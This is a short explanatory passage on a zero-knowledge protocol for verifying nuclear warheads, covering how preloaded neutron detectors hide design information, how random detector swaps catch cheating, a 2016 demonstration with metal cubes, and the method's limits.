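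Inspectors may also need to check that an object is a real warhead, such as before a state dismantles it under a treaty. Measurements that proved this could reveal the design. Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a solution in *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2014). Inspectors fire neutrons through the object and count how many reach each detector behind it. Beforehand, the owner secretly loads each detector with enough counts that a real warhead would bring every total to the same number, say 1,000. If a real warhead would let 300 neutrons through to one detector, the owner loads that detector with 700 counts. A real warhead then gives about 1,000 at every detector, and the inspectors learn nothing else. A fake that let 400 neutrons through to that detector would bring its total to 1,100.

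The owner could cheat by loading the detectors to suit a fake. To guard against this, the owner prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspectors decide at random which set to use on the object and which on a warhead they already trust. A set rigged for the fake has a 50% chance of ending up behind the trusted warhead, where it would give the wrong totals. After five rounds with new detectors, the chance of cheating successfully is 1 in 32.

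Philippe and colleagues demonstrated the method in 2016 with arrangements of metal cubes instead of warheads. To use it under a treaty, both sides would have to trust the detectors, and inspectors would need a real warhead for comparison. They might take one from a missile they chose at random, since a state is unlikely to put fakes on missiles it depends on. No computer, however powerful, could extract the design from totals that are the same everywhere. But a mistake in loading the detectors could reveal part of the design, and the method can't find undeclared warheads.
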